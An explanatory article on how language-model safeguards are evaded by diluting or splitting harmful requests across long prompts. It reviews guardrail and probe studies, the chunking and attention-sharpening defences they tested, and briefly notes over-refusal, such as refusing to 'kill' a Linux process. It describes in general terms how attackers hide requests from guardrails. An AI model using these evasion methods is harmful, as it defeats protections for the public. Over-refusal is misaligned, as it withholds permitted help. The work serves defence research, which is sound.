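# Defences against context manipulation in language models: judging the whole prompt for harmful intent

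## What it means to judge a whole prompt

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, such as instructions for making weapons, and often run other programs alongside them to catch what the training misses. These safeguards work best on short messages that openly ask for something dangerous. Context manipulation is an attempt to get past the safeguards by changing how a harmful request is presented in the text the model receives. One form is dilution, which surrounds a harmful passage with so much harmless text that the passage is only a small share of the whole. Another is splitting, which divides a harmful request into parts, none of which states the request.

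The obvious defence is to judge everything the model receives as a whole, instead of only the latest message or the most alarming phrase. This requires two different skills, and a method can be good at one and nearly useless at the other.

### What the model receives

The prompt, or context, is all the text that a model receives before it answers. It usually holds far more than the last thing the user typed. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the input is a list of messages, and each message carries a role that records its origin. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages mostly from the person at the keyboard. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs that the model has called, such as a web search. Any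 of these may contain pasted documents. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern other matters.)

Developers can send assistant messages that the model never wrote, so a safeguard cannot assume that the model's apparent earlier replies are genuine. The prompt may also omit part of the conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest.

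A prompt may also be very long. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 mentions prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Four tokens usually make about three English words, so 272,000 tokens is about 200,000 words.

OpenAI also ranks the parts of a prompt by authority. Instructions inside quoted text or tool output have no authority by default, and the model should ignore them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. This ranking only determines whose instructions the model follows. A safeguard should still check pasted documents for evidence of harm, because a diluted passage is likely to be there.

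### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to continue text by training on a lot of it. Refusal comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models. Developers attach a written safety policy to a training prompt, have a model reason through the policy and answer, and use a second model to filter out answers that break the policy. They then train on the reasoning and the answer with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Next, in reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and adjust it to produce answers that score well.

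For years, safety training taught models either to comply with a prompt or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues think this made refusal brittle, because models learned to react to the intent that the wording suggested. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two prompts that asked for exactly the same information in different words. It answered one in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, and set the reward to *h* × *s*. A wholly unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, and the model has less incentive to rely entirely on a guess about the user's intent.

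None of this is guaranteed to work. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on three small open models. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, that did not reduce general ability, and that developers could correct with small edits, but no method achieved all three. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains its Claude models towards, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to them.

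Training can also make models too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a program) because the question contained the word "kill".

### What a guardrail adds

Because trained refusal is unreliable, operators often add a guardrail, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) define a guardrail as a function that assigns one of these labels to either the prompt alone or the prompt joined to the answer. The guardrails they study are language models, which compute a score for each word they might produce next. The guardrail flags the text if "unsafe" scores higher than "safe". An operator can also convert the difference between the two scores into a number from 0 to 1 and block text above a chosen threshold.

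A separate guardrail is useful because it has one job, an operator can replace it without retraining the main model, and wording that gets the main model to answer won't necessarily work on the guardrail. But both systems process text in much the same way, and Chen and colleagues point out that developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short text.

### Attention as a fixed budget

Attention is the operation by which a language model gives some tokens more weight than others. For the token at position *i*, the model computes a score against each token *j* available to it, and then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax. In the notation of *FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on training models for long inputs, the score is

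$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

and the weight that softmax gives to token *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d_k$ numbers that the model derives from the two tokens. The weights always add up to one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats this total as a budget that more positions must share as the text grows.

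Suppose that only one token matters and that its score exceeds every other token's by 5. Among *n* tokens, its attention weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$. It receives 60% of the attention among 100 tokens, but less than 4% among 4,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows more generally that with any fixed score advantage, a token's weight approaches zero as the text lengthens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length for the token to keep its share. Keeping half the attention requires an advantage of about 4.6 among 100 tokens and about 8.3 among 4,000.

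This arithmetic alone supports only a cautious conclusion, because a model runs many attention operations in many layers, and training can teach some of them to produce larger gaps. The pressure is still real, though, and position adds to it. *FocuSFT* reports that tokens at the start and end of a prompt tend to receive more weight than their relevance warrants, which leaves less for a passage in the middle.

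### The average, the maximum and the joint judgement

An invented example shows how dilution and splitting each affect a detector. A 4,000-word prompt contains a 40-word harmful passage. The detector gives that passage a harm score of 0.95 and the rest of the prompt 0.02, and the operator blocks anything that scores above 0.5.

If the detector averages over words, the prompt scores (40 × 0.95 + 3,960 × 0.02) / 4,000, or 0.029, and passes easily because the harmful passage makes up only 1% of the text. If the detector instead cuts the prompt into a hundred pieces of 40 words and takes the highest score, the prompt scores 0.95 and the operator blocks it, assuming that one piece contains the whole passage. Scoring small parts separately therefore helps against dilution. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails caught, on average, about three-quarters of harmful passages in short inputs but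 only about a quarter when harmless text lengthened the input to some 32,000 words.

Now suppose the attacker divides the request into four parts, each in a different piece of the prompt and each scoring 0.20. The maximum score is 0.20, so the prompt passes. Using smaller pieces will not help, because no piece is recognisably harmful on its own.

If we treat each score as an independent chance of harm and compute the chance that at least one piece is harmful, the split prompt scores 0.94, but a harmless prompt of the same length also scores high.

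| Rule | Harmless prompt | Diluted passage | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the pieces | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Maximum of the pieces | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chance that at least one piece is harmful | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Small scores from a hundred parts add up to a large one, so at a threshold of 0.5 this rule would block nearly every long document. The four parts are dangerous because of what they mean together, which four scores of 0.20 do not capture. Four unrelated remarks about household chemicals could receive the same scores. Distinguishing the two cases requires a joint judgement, which assesses the combined content of the parts.

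Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, define splitting precisely by two conditions. No part may state the complete request, and the parts together must imply an objective equivalent to it. To refuse such a request, a model has to retrieve the relevant parts, combine them, and then recognise that it should refuse the result. Fu and colleagues found that models often retrieve and combine the parts correctly but then answer the request.

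So defending against one of the two attacks can make the other harder to detect. Cutting a prompt into small pieces makes a diluted harmful passage a larger share of the piece that contains it, but every cut may separate parts that make sense only together. Judging the prompt as a whole keeps those parts together, but the harmful passage is diluted again. A detector also cannot check every combination of pieces, since a hundred pieces contain 3,921,225 different groups of four, and some of those will look harmful by chance.

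Attention falls between the first two rules in the table. It produces a weighted average, which becomes a plain average when all the scores are equal and approaches the maximum when one score is much higher than the rest. It can also relate distant parts of a text to each other, which neither rule can. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model has learned to do this for harmful requests.

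### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester tries the maximum rule on 200 unsafe prompts, 100 with a diluted passage and 100 with a split request. The rule flags all the diluted prompts and none of the split ones. Its unsafe recall, the share of unsafe inputs that a detector labels unsafe, is 50%. That figure doesn't show how much the results differ between the two attacks, which is a good reason to report recall separately for each attack.

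Suppose the rule also flags 40 of the 800 harmless prompts, perhaps because they quote a crime novel. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector labels unsafe, which is 5% here. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, instead report safe recall, the share of harmless inputs that the detector labels safe, which is 95% here.

Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use, so even a five per cent false-positive rate makes most alarms false. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 prompts this detector flags 50 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, which means about one alarm in a hundred is justified.

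The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful help they wanted, so it measures the whole system. The 100 split requests got past the guardrail, but the main model could still refuse them. If it refused 40 and helped with 60, the attack success rate would be 60 out of 200, or 30%, even though the guardrail missed half the attacks. The figure depends on what counts as help. Fu and colleagues have an automated judge score each answer from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as a successful attack, which excludes vague or partial answers.

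### Which intent a text can show

All these measures require someone to decide which prompts are harmful, and that decision usually depends on intent. Intent is easiest to judge when the user states it. Anthropic's guidance for Claude is that the model should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but decline if the user adds that they want the knife to kill their sister. OpenAI similarly wants its models to refuse once a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if they would have given the same information in another context.

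Implied intent is what a competent reader would conclude from the whole text, even though no single sentence states it. A split request has implied intent, and judging its parts together is an attempt to recover it. Competent readers will sometimes disagree about what a text implies. Yuan and colleagues had a model classify prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone. "Malicious" covered harm that the text either stated or strongly implied. They concede that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier leaned towards caution, marking some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

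Users with different purposes, such as a toxicologist and a poisoner, can send the same prompt, and a safeguard that sees only the words must treat them alike. Asking users about their purpose would prove little, since the poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist. OpenAI tells its models not to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intent. Anthropic accepts that Claude typically cannot verify such claims, but holds that an unverified reason can still make a harmless reading more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result.

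Anthropic handles the uncertainty by having Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This makes the answer more like a policy than a judgment about one person. Some tasks could cause so much harm that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. With others, Claude should help even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer. Anthropic suggests that this exercise may also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces. It may, if the pieces together narrow down who would plausibly send them. Otherwise, Claude would give a malicious user the same answer as a legitimate one.

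## How harmless text hides a harmful passage from a guardrail

A guardrail may miss a harmful passage in a long prompt because it handles long text badly whatever the text contains, or because the harmless text hides a passage the guardrail would have recognised on its own. Operators would like to know which, because the first problem may require retraining, while the second may only require showing the guardrail the passage with less text around it. Chen and colleagues designed their August 2026 study to distinguish the two.

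### A harmful passage in a growing text

They began with passages from 17 existing guardrail tests, each already labelled safe or unsafe. For filler, they took text from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles and removed every piece that any guardrail on a screening panel classified as unsafe. They then added enough filler to each passage to reach one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, and placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Half the inputs had random filler, and the other half had filler on a topic similar to the passage's. This produced 30,400 inputs, 17,600 with an unsafe passage and 12,800 with a safe one.

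As these inputs get longer, the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of the text. The researchers therefore built 8,800 control inputs, each made of one unsafe passage repeated until it filled the target length. A control input of 32,768 words is as long as the longest of the other inputs, but all of its text is harmful.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting. With harmless filler, average unsafe recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768, compared with a fall from 85.4% to 67.5% in the control. Average safe recall barely changed as the filler grew. The researchers report a fall of 1.3 points, but their figures for the individual guardrails average to a rise of 1.3 points. In either case, longer filler made the guardrails miss much more harm without raising many more false alarms on average.

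The averages hide a huge spread. These are the unsafe recall figures, in per cent, for five of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
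| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

At 256 words, WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model from OpenAI. At 32,768 words, it caught almost none of the harmful passages, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught more than two-thirds. An operator who chose between them using short tests would have picked the worse one for long documents.

Recall clearly tends to fall as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues call this decline monotonic, but in their table recall rose at some point for three guardrails. NemotronGuard V2 gained eight points between 4,096 and 32,768 words, and NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 each gained less than three points between the two longest lengths shown.

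Some of the collapse comes from formatting failures rather than misjudgement. On very long inputs, a few guardrails stopped producing output in the required format, and the researchers counted every unreadable output as wrong. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's were unreadable. An operator could block any prompt that produces an unreadable output, which would catch more harmful prompts but also block many harmless ones.

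### Competition or reassurance

Recall fell by 50.9 points with filler and by 17.9 in the control, which suggests that length alone accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. Length's share may be somewhat larger, because the control repeats the passage a hundred times. This gives the guardrails a hundred chances to detect it, which probably raises recall and could offset some of the harm that length does.

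The control also removes the filler entirely, so it cannot show how the filler affects the guardrail. The filler might compete with the harmful passage for attention, or the guardrail might treat it as evidence that the input is harmless.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for the second possibility. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, a common arrangement in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts of five guardrails with and without them. On average 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When they repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from tests of excessive caution, about 14% of the verdicts changed, and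 most changes were corrections. The added text therefore pushed the guardrails towards "safe" whether the question was harmful or harmless. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when an input is complicated.

Chen and colleagues later replaced the English Wikipedia text with real conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the average recall of six guardrails fell by 41.3 points with conversations, 34.7 with code and 33.0 with Chinese Wikipedia. So a learned link between encyclopaedic English and safety cannot be the whole explanation, although the guardrails might still treat harmless text of any kind as a sign of safety.

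The two studies also disagree about length. She and colleagues found that a single document caused most of the changed verdicts and that going up to ten added few more, so they concluded that length was unlikely to be the main cause. Part of this disagreement comes from their measure, which counts changes in both directions. As the number of documents rose from one to ten, the share of Llama Guard 4's changes that were for the worse rose from 55% to 95%, so the extra documents did harm that the total partly hid. But some of the disagreement looks real. In She and colleagues' main test, the least stable guardrail changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful questions, whereas Llama Guard 3 had lost 40 points of recall by 4,096 words in Chen and colleagues' test. She and colleagues put the question and the documents into a standard template, which may have made the question easier to pick out than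 a passage dropped into running text.

Guardrails also caught harmful passages more often at the start or end of Chen et al.'s prompts than in between, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. Filler on a similar topic made passages slightly easier to catch, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, perhaps because it kept the prompt on the risky subject. The effect of topic was less consistent in She et al.'s tests, where replacing relevant documents with random ones made three guardrails more stable and the other two less stable.

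### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of six of the guardrails to find out how the filler changed the verdict. A guardrail of this kind computes its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the last token of its input. The researchers added up the attention that this token gave to the unsafe passage, averaged over the whole model. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail. The input had grown 128-fold, so the passage still received far more than its proportional share of attention, but not enough to offset the added text.

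Next they measured the margin between the two scores,

$$m = \ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

where a positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". With harmless filler, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails, and for several of them much of the distribution fell below zero. In the control, most margins stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Attention, margin and recall fell together, but length might have lowered each one separately. Chen and colleagues checked this across 48 combinations of guardrail and length. With length held constant, guardrails that kept more attention on the harmful passage still tended to keep a larger margin (a correlation of 0.65), and those with a larger margin tended to have higher recall (0.83). However, much of the remaining variation must be between the six guardrails, which is a small sample. The researchers say the result is consistent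 with a causal chain but doesn't prove one.

Hiding parts of the input gives better evidence. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the six guardrails flagged 47.8% of the unsafe inputs. When the researchers hid the filler and left only the harmful passage visible, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and showed the same amount of filler instead, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the harmful passage stayed visible. With the passage hidden, there should have been nothing to flag, so some of the apparent successes on full inputs may be false alarms that happened to fall on unsafe inputs.

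The other intervention dealt with individual attention heads. A head is one of the many attention operations in a model, each with its own weights. Attention to the harmful passage was very uneven, with 5% of the heads supplying between 28% and 52% of it. To find heads that reliably picked out the passage, the researchers computed for each head

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}} / n_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

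where *A* is the attention that the head gives to a stretch of text and *n* is the number of tokens in it. A head with σ = 1 gives a token of the passage no more attention than a token of filler. They ranked the heads by σ at every length and kept the 5% that ranked highest most consistently. Most of these sat between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. They were largely heads that already attended to such passages in the general-purpose model from which the guardrail was made, and guardrail training had strengthened them.

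The researchers then multiplied these heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8, rescaling the weights to still add up to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points, so the selected heads do contribute to the verdict. But hiding the filler had raised recall by 22.5 points, and even the eightfold boost recovered less than a third of that. Much of the filler's effect probably comes through other heads or earlier tokens, or through what the filler suggests about the input.

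### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, had earlier described a similar effect in models' own refusals. They took 100 harmful requests and used several known attack methods to surround them with text that made four small open models more likely to comply. For each head they compared the attention on the request during the attack with the attention it received alone,

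$$r = \frac{p_{\text{during}}}{p_{\text{alone}}}$$

One of the methods adjusts a short added text by trial and error. In Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during this process. The added text stayed the same length throughout, so the fall came from its content, which drew attention away from the request.

Filler adds thousands of small terms to the softmax denominator, and an adjusted attack text can have the same effect by adding a few large ones. Both leave less attention for the harmful request, so the same fix is worth trying on both.

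Hu and colleagues also tested the reverse by replacing more and more of the attack text with a neutral placeholder. Attention to the request recovered, and the attacks succeeded less often. Two existing defences that alter parts of the user's prompt had the same two effects. This is still mostly evidence that attention and refusal are correlated, because replacing attack text also removes its other effects, such as setting up a fictional scene.

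### Repairs that need no retraining

The simplest fix is to check the input in smaller pieces, so that less harmless text surrounds a harmful passage. Chen and colleagues split the input into chunks of *W* words, where *W* is 64, 128, 256 or 512. They run the guardrail on each chunk separately and flag the whole input if any chunk is judged unsafe, which is the maximum rule from the earlier example.

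Their second repair leaves the input whole and sharpens attention in the selected heads. Using the scores $z_{ij}$ from the attention formula above, it divides every score by a temperature τ between 0 and 1 before applying softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}/\tau}}$$

Dividing the scores by a number below one widens the gaps between them. In the earlier example, a token with a score advantage of 5 received less than 4% of the attention among 4,000 tokens. With τ = 0.5, its advantage doubles to 10 and its share rises to about 85%.

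Sharpening doesn't change the order of the attention scores, so it can help only if the right token already has the highest score. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) includes a proof that lowering the temperature always makes attention less spread out, but the attention can still be concentrated on the wrong text. Chen and colleagues reduce that risk by sharpening only the heads that favoured unsafe passages at every length.

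The best temperature might also depend on how much text competes for attention. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the temperature that worked best on a puzzle with 8 cards failed with 48. A temperature that fell as the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. Even a temperature of zero, which gives all the attention to the highest score, could not correct wrong scores. Real guardrails didn't follow this pattern. On average, the best setting Chen and colleagues tried was τ = 0.5 at every length, and colder settings did worse. This may mean that the heads' scores are too unreliable for much more sharpening to help.

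Because the best chunk size and the best set of heads varied with length, Chen and colleagues added a lookup step. The guardrail first judges the whole input, and an "unsafe" verdict stands. If the verdict is "safe", the software looks up which chunk size or sharpening setting did best during development for inputs of that length and type (prompt or answer), and applies it, or does nothing if that did best.

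They judged "best" by F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are unsafe:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They chose the settings on 70% of the passages and tested them on the rest and on four other collections of long inputs. The table gives the averages for six guardrails. Two of the collections contain only harmful inputs, so their figures are unsafe recall.

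| Test | Measure | No repair | Chunks | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia filler | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Requests preceded by many harmful dialogues | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Requests inside harmless generated text | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long model answers, first set | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long model answers, second set | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

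Chunking gained 21.8 points on average, and sharpening gained 12.6. Nearly all of the improvement came from weak guardrails. Chunking improved both NemotronGuard models by about 40 points and Qwen3Guard by less than two, and it did not improve PolyGuard. Some of the gain also came from fixing badly formatted answers. When harmful dialogues preceded the request, YuFeng-XGuard gave unreadable answers 88% of the time, and chunking raised its recall from 10.6% to 100%.

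The lookup step adds little. Using one fixed chunk size for all lengths raised the average score over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure, which includes the lookup, raised it to 83.6. An operator who wants a simpler method could skip the lookup and keep most of the improvement.

Chunking requires more computation than sharpening. On the longest inputs, the full chunking procedure processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, while sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. Chunking also raised the false positive rate on the first test from 16.9% to 29.4%, compared with 21.9% for sharpening. However, chunking works with a guardrail that the operator can use only through a company's service, whereas sharpening requires direct access to the model's attention heads.

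Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on both sets of long model answers, on one of them from 24.9% to 15.8%. This should be impossible if the procedure never overturns an "unsafe" verdict. The guardrail probably gave an unreadable answer on some harmless inputs at first, which counted as a false positive, and then gave a readable one on the second try.

Hu and colleagues had already tried sharpening on the models themselves. Their version applies the temperature to every head but keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged, so that the model doesn't attend less to the answer it is writing. They tested it on attack prompts that had succeeded against the unprotected models. On average, 51% still succeeded, and the model's answers to ordinary requests beat those of a reference model 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%. Attack success varied widely between models, with 28% of the attacks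 still working on Gemma 2 9B and 75% on Mistral 7B. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but made ordinary answers worse.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also let the attack adapt to the defence, by running one attack method again from the beginning against the sharpened models. It succeeded 42% of the time without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of this improvement came from the two models that had been easiest to attack. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 11% to 9%.

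Sharpening may work better on a model's own answers than on a guardrail. Hu and colleagues point out that if attention settles on the attack text instead of the request, the model may lose track of what the attacker wanted and give a useless answer, in which case the attack still fails. A guardrail in the same position labels the prompt as safe.

### The price of many chunks

Operators already use chunking. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document to take control of the model reading it. Most of the detectors truncate long inputs and ignore the rest. Meta instead tells users of its Prompt Guard detector to split the text into 512-token segments, and the researchers kept the highest score from any segment.

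The trouble is that every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability *p*, and that its errors on different chunks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a prompt with *N* chunks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Even an excellent guardrail that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless chunks (*p* = 0.1%) has a 12% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless prompt of 128 chunks. To keep that chance down to 1%, it could make only about one error in 12,700 harmless chunks. The same arithmetic applies to any detector that flags a text based on its highest-scoring part, including some activation probes.

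Chen and colleagues measured the actual overhead using fixed chunk sizes without the lookup step. These are their averages for six guardrails at 32,768 words.

| Chunk size | Chunks | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 64 | 34.9% | 77.5 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.4% | 78.1 |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.7% | 77.4 |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.5% | 76.1 |

F1 hardly changes from row to row, while the false positive rate more than doubles. False positives lower F1 only slightly here because more than half the test inputs are unsafe, so even a detector that flags too much is often right. In ordinary use, at the earlier rate of one harmful prompt in 1,000, only about one alarm in 450 from a guardrail with 256-word chunks would be justified, even if it caught every harmful prompt.

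The measured rates don't carry over directly to other documents. Many of the safe passages in the test sound harmful, and the guardrails wrongly flagged 14.2% of the inputs that fitted into one 256-word chunk. If that rate holds for the chunk with the safe passage, the figure of 45.4% implies an error rate of about 0.4% for each chunk of filler, several times the 0.1% assumed above. The same calculation for inputs of 16 chunks gives about 1.1%. Because these two rates differ, the errors are not independent. Some documents or guardrails probably produce many of the false alarms, and the formula exaggerates how quickly they accumulate. Real documents might still trigger more false alarms than Chen and colleagues' filler, from which they had removed anything that looked unsafe to their screening panel.

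Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off for prompt injection in *LongPIBench*. They hid instructions in long papers, CVs, emails and code, and most detectors either flagged nearly every document or missed nearly every attack. When they split the documents into segments and flagged any document with a suspicious segment, smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but sharply increased false alarms. An operator can raise the score needed to flag a segment, but will then miss some of the harmful passages that splitting was supposed to reveal.

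Changing the threshold does not solve the problem of split requests. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Overflow* that combining the scores of separately judged segments cannot recover a meaning that spans several of them. With sharpening, the guardrail still reads the parts together, but Chen and colleagues chose the heads for their ability to find a single harmful passage, and every test in their study contains text that is harmful on its own.

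## Detectors that read the model's internal states

A guardrail has to read the whole prompt separately from the main model, and chunking or sharpening makes it read some of the text again. An activation probe avoids most of this extra computation because it is a small classifier that works on numbers the main model already computes while processing the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on public versions of Gemini.

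### What a probe reads

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues record the hidden states at the layer halfway through the model, so a prompt of *n* tokens gives the probe *n* hidden states.

A small neural network condenses each state into a shorter list, $y_j$. The probe multiplies this by a list of learned weights, $v$, and adds up the results to give the token a score:

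$$s_j = v \cdot y_j$$

A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one score for the prompt.

Training changes only the probe, not the main model. The researchers used 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Each prompt had a single label, and nobody marked which words were harmful, so the probe had to learn which hidden states tend to occur in harmful prompts. Because results vary with the random starting values, the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. Running a trained probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the prompt.

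### From token scores to one verdict

Mean pooling takes the plain average of the token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Attention pooling takes a weighted average. A second list of learned weights, $q$, determines how much each token counts:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot y_j}\, s_j}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest score. It does this for several heads, each with its own weights $v_h$, and adds up the results:

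$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The maximum of rolling means first averages the scores within every window of *w* neighbouring tokens, and then takes the highest average. The Gemini version uses windows of ten tokens and weights the tokens in each window by attention, $\alpha_j$:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

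An invented example shows the difference. Three harmful tokens score 3, 4 and 3, and every harmless token scores −2, so a ten-token prompt might have the scores

−2, −2, −2, 3, 4, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2

A longer prompt has the same three harmful tokens and thousands more that score −2. A third prompt is harmless, but one token scores 4, perhaps the word "exploit" in a code comment. For attention pooling, suppose each high-scoring token also has an attention score 5 higher than the rest. The rolling means use windows of three equally weighted tokens, each rule has one head, and the operator blocks any prompt that scores above 1.

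| Pooling rule | Harmful passage, 10 tokens | Harmful passage, 10,000 tokens | Stray token, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.40 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 3.25 | −1.77 | −1.91 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

Mean pooling misses the passage even among ten tokens. Attention pooling catches it among ten but misses it among 10,000, where thousands of small weights outweigh three large ones. MultiMax catches it at any length but gives the stray token the same score. The rolling means distinguish the passage from the stray token because the stray token's neighbours lower its window's score. This depends on the attention weights, though. If the stray token kept its higher attention weight inside the window, as it could in the Gemini version, the window would score 3.9 instead of 0.

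### Long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues built long attacks by adding whole code repositories before, after or on both sides of short harmful requests. To test for false alarms, they lengthened ordinary coding requests in a similar way, to more than 900,000 tokens on average. They also tested conversations and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks here are short harmful requests altered by publicly known methods of getting past safeguards. All figures in the table below are percentages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the language model itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

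| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attack conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 70.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
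| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 8.7 |

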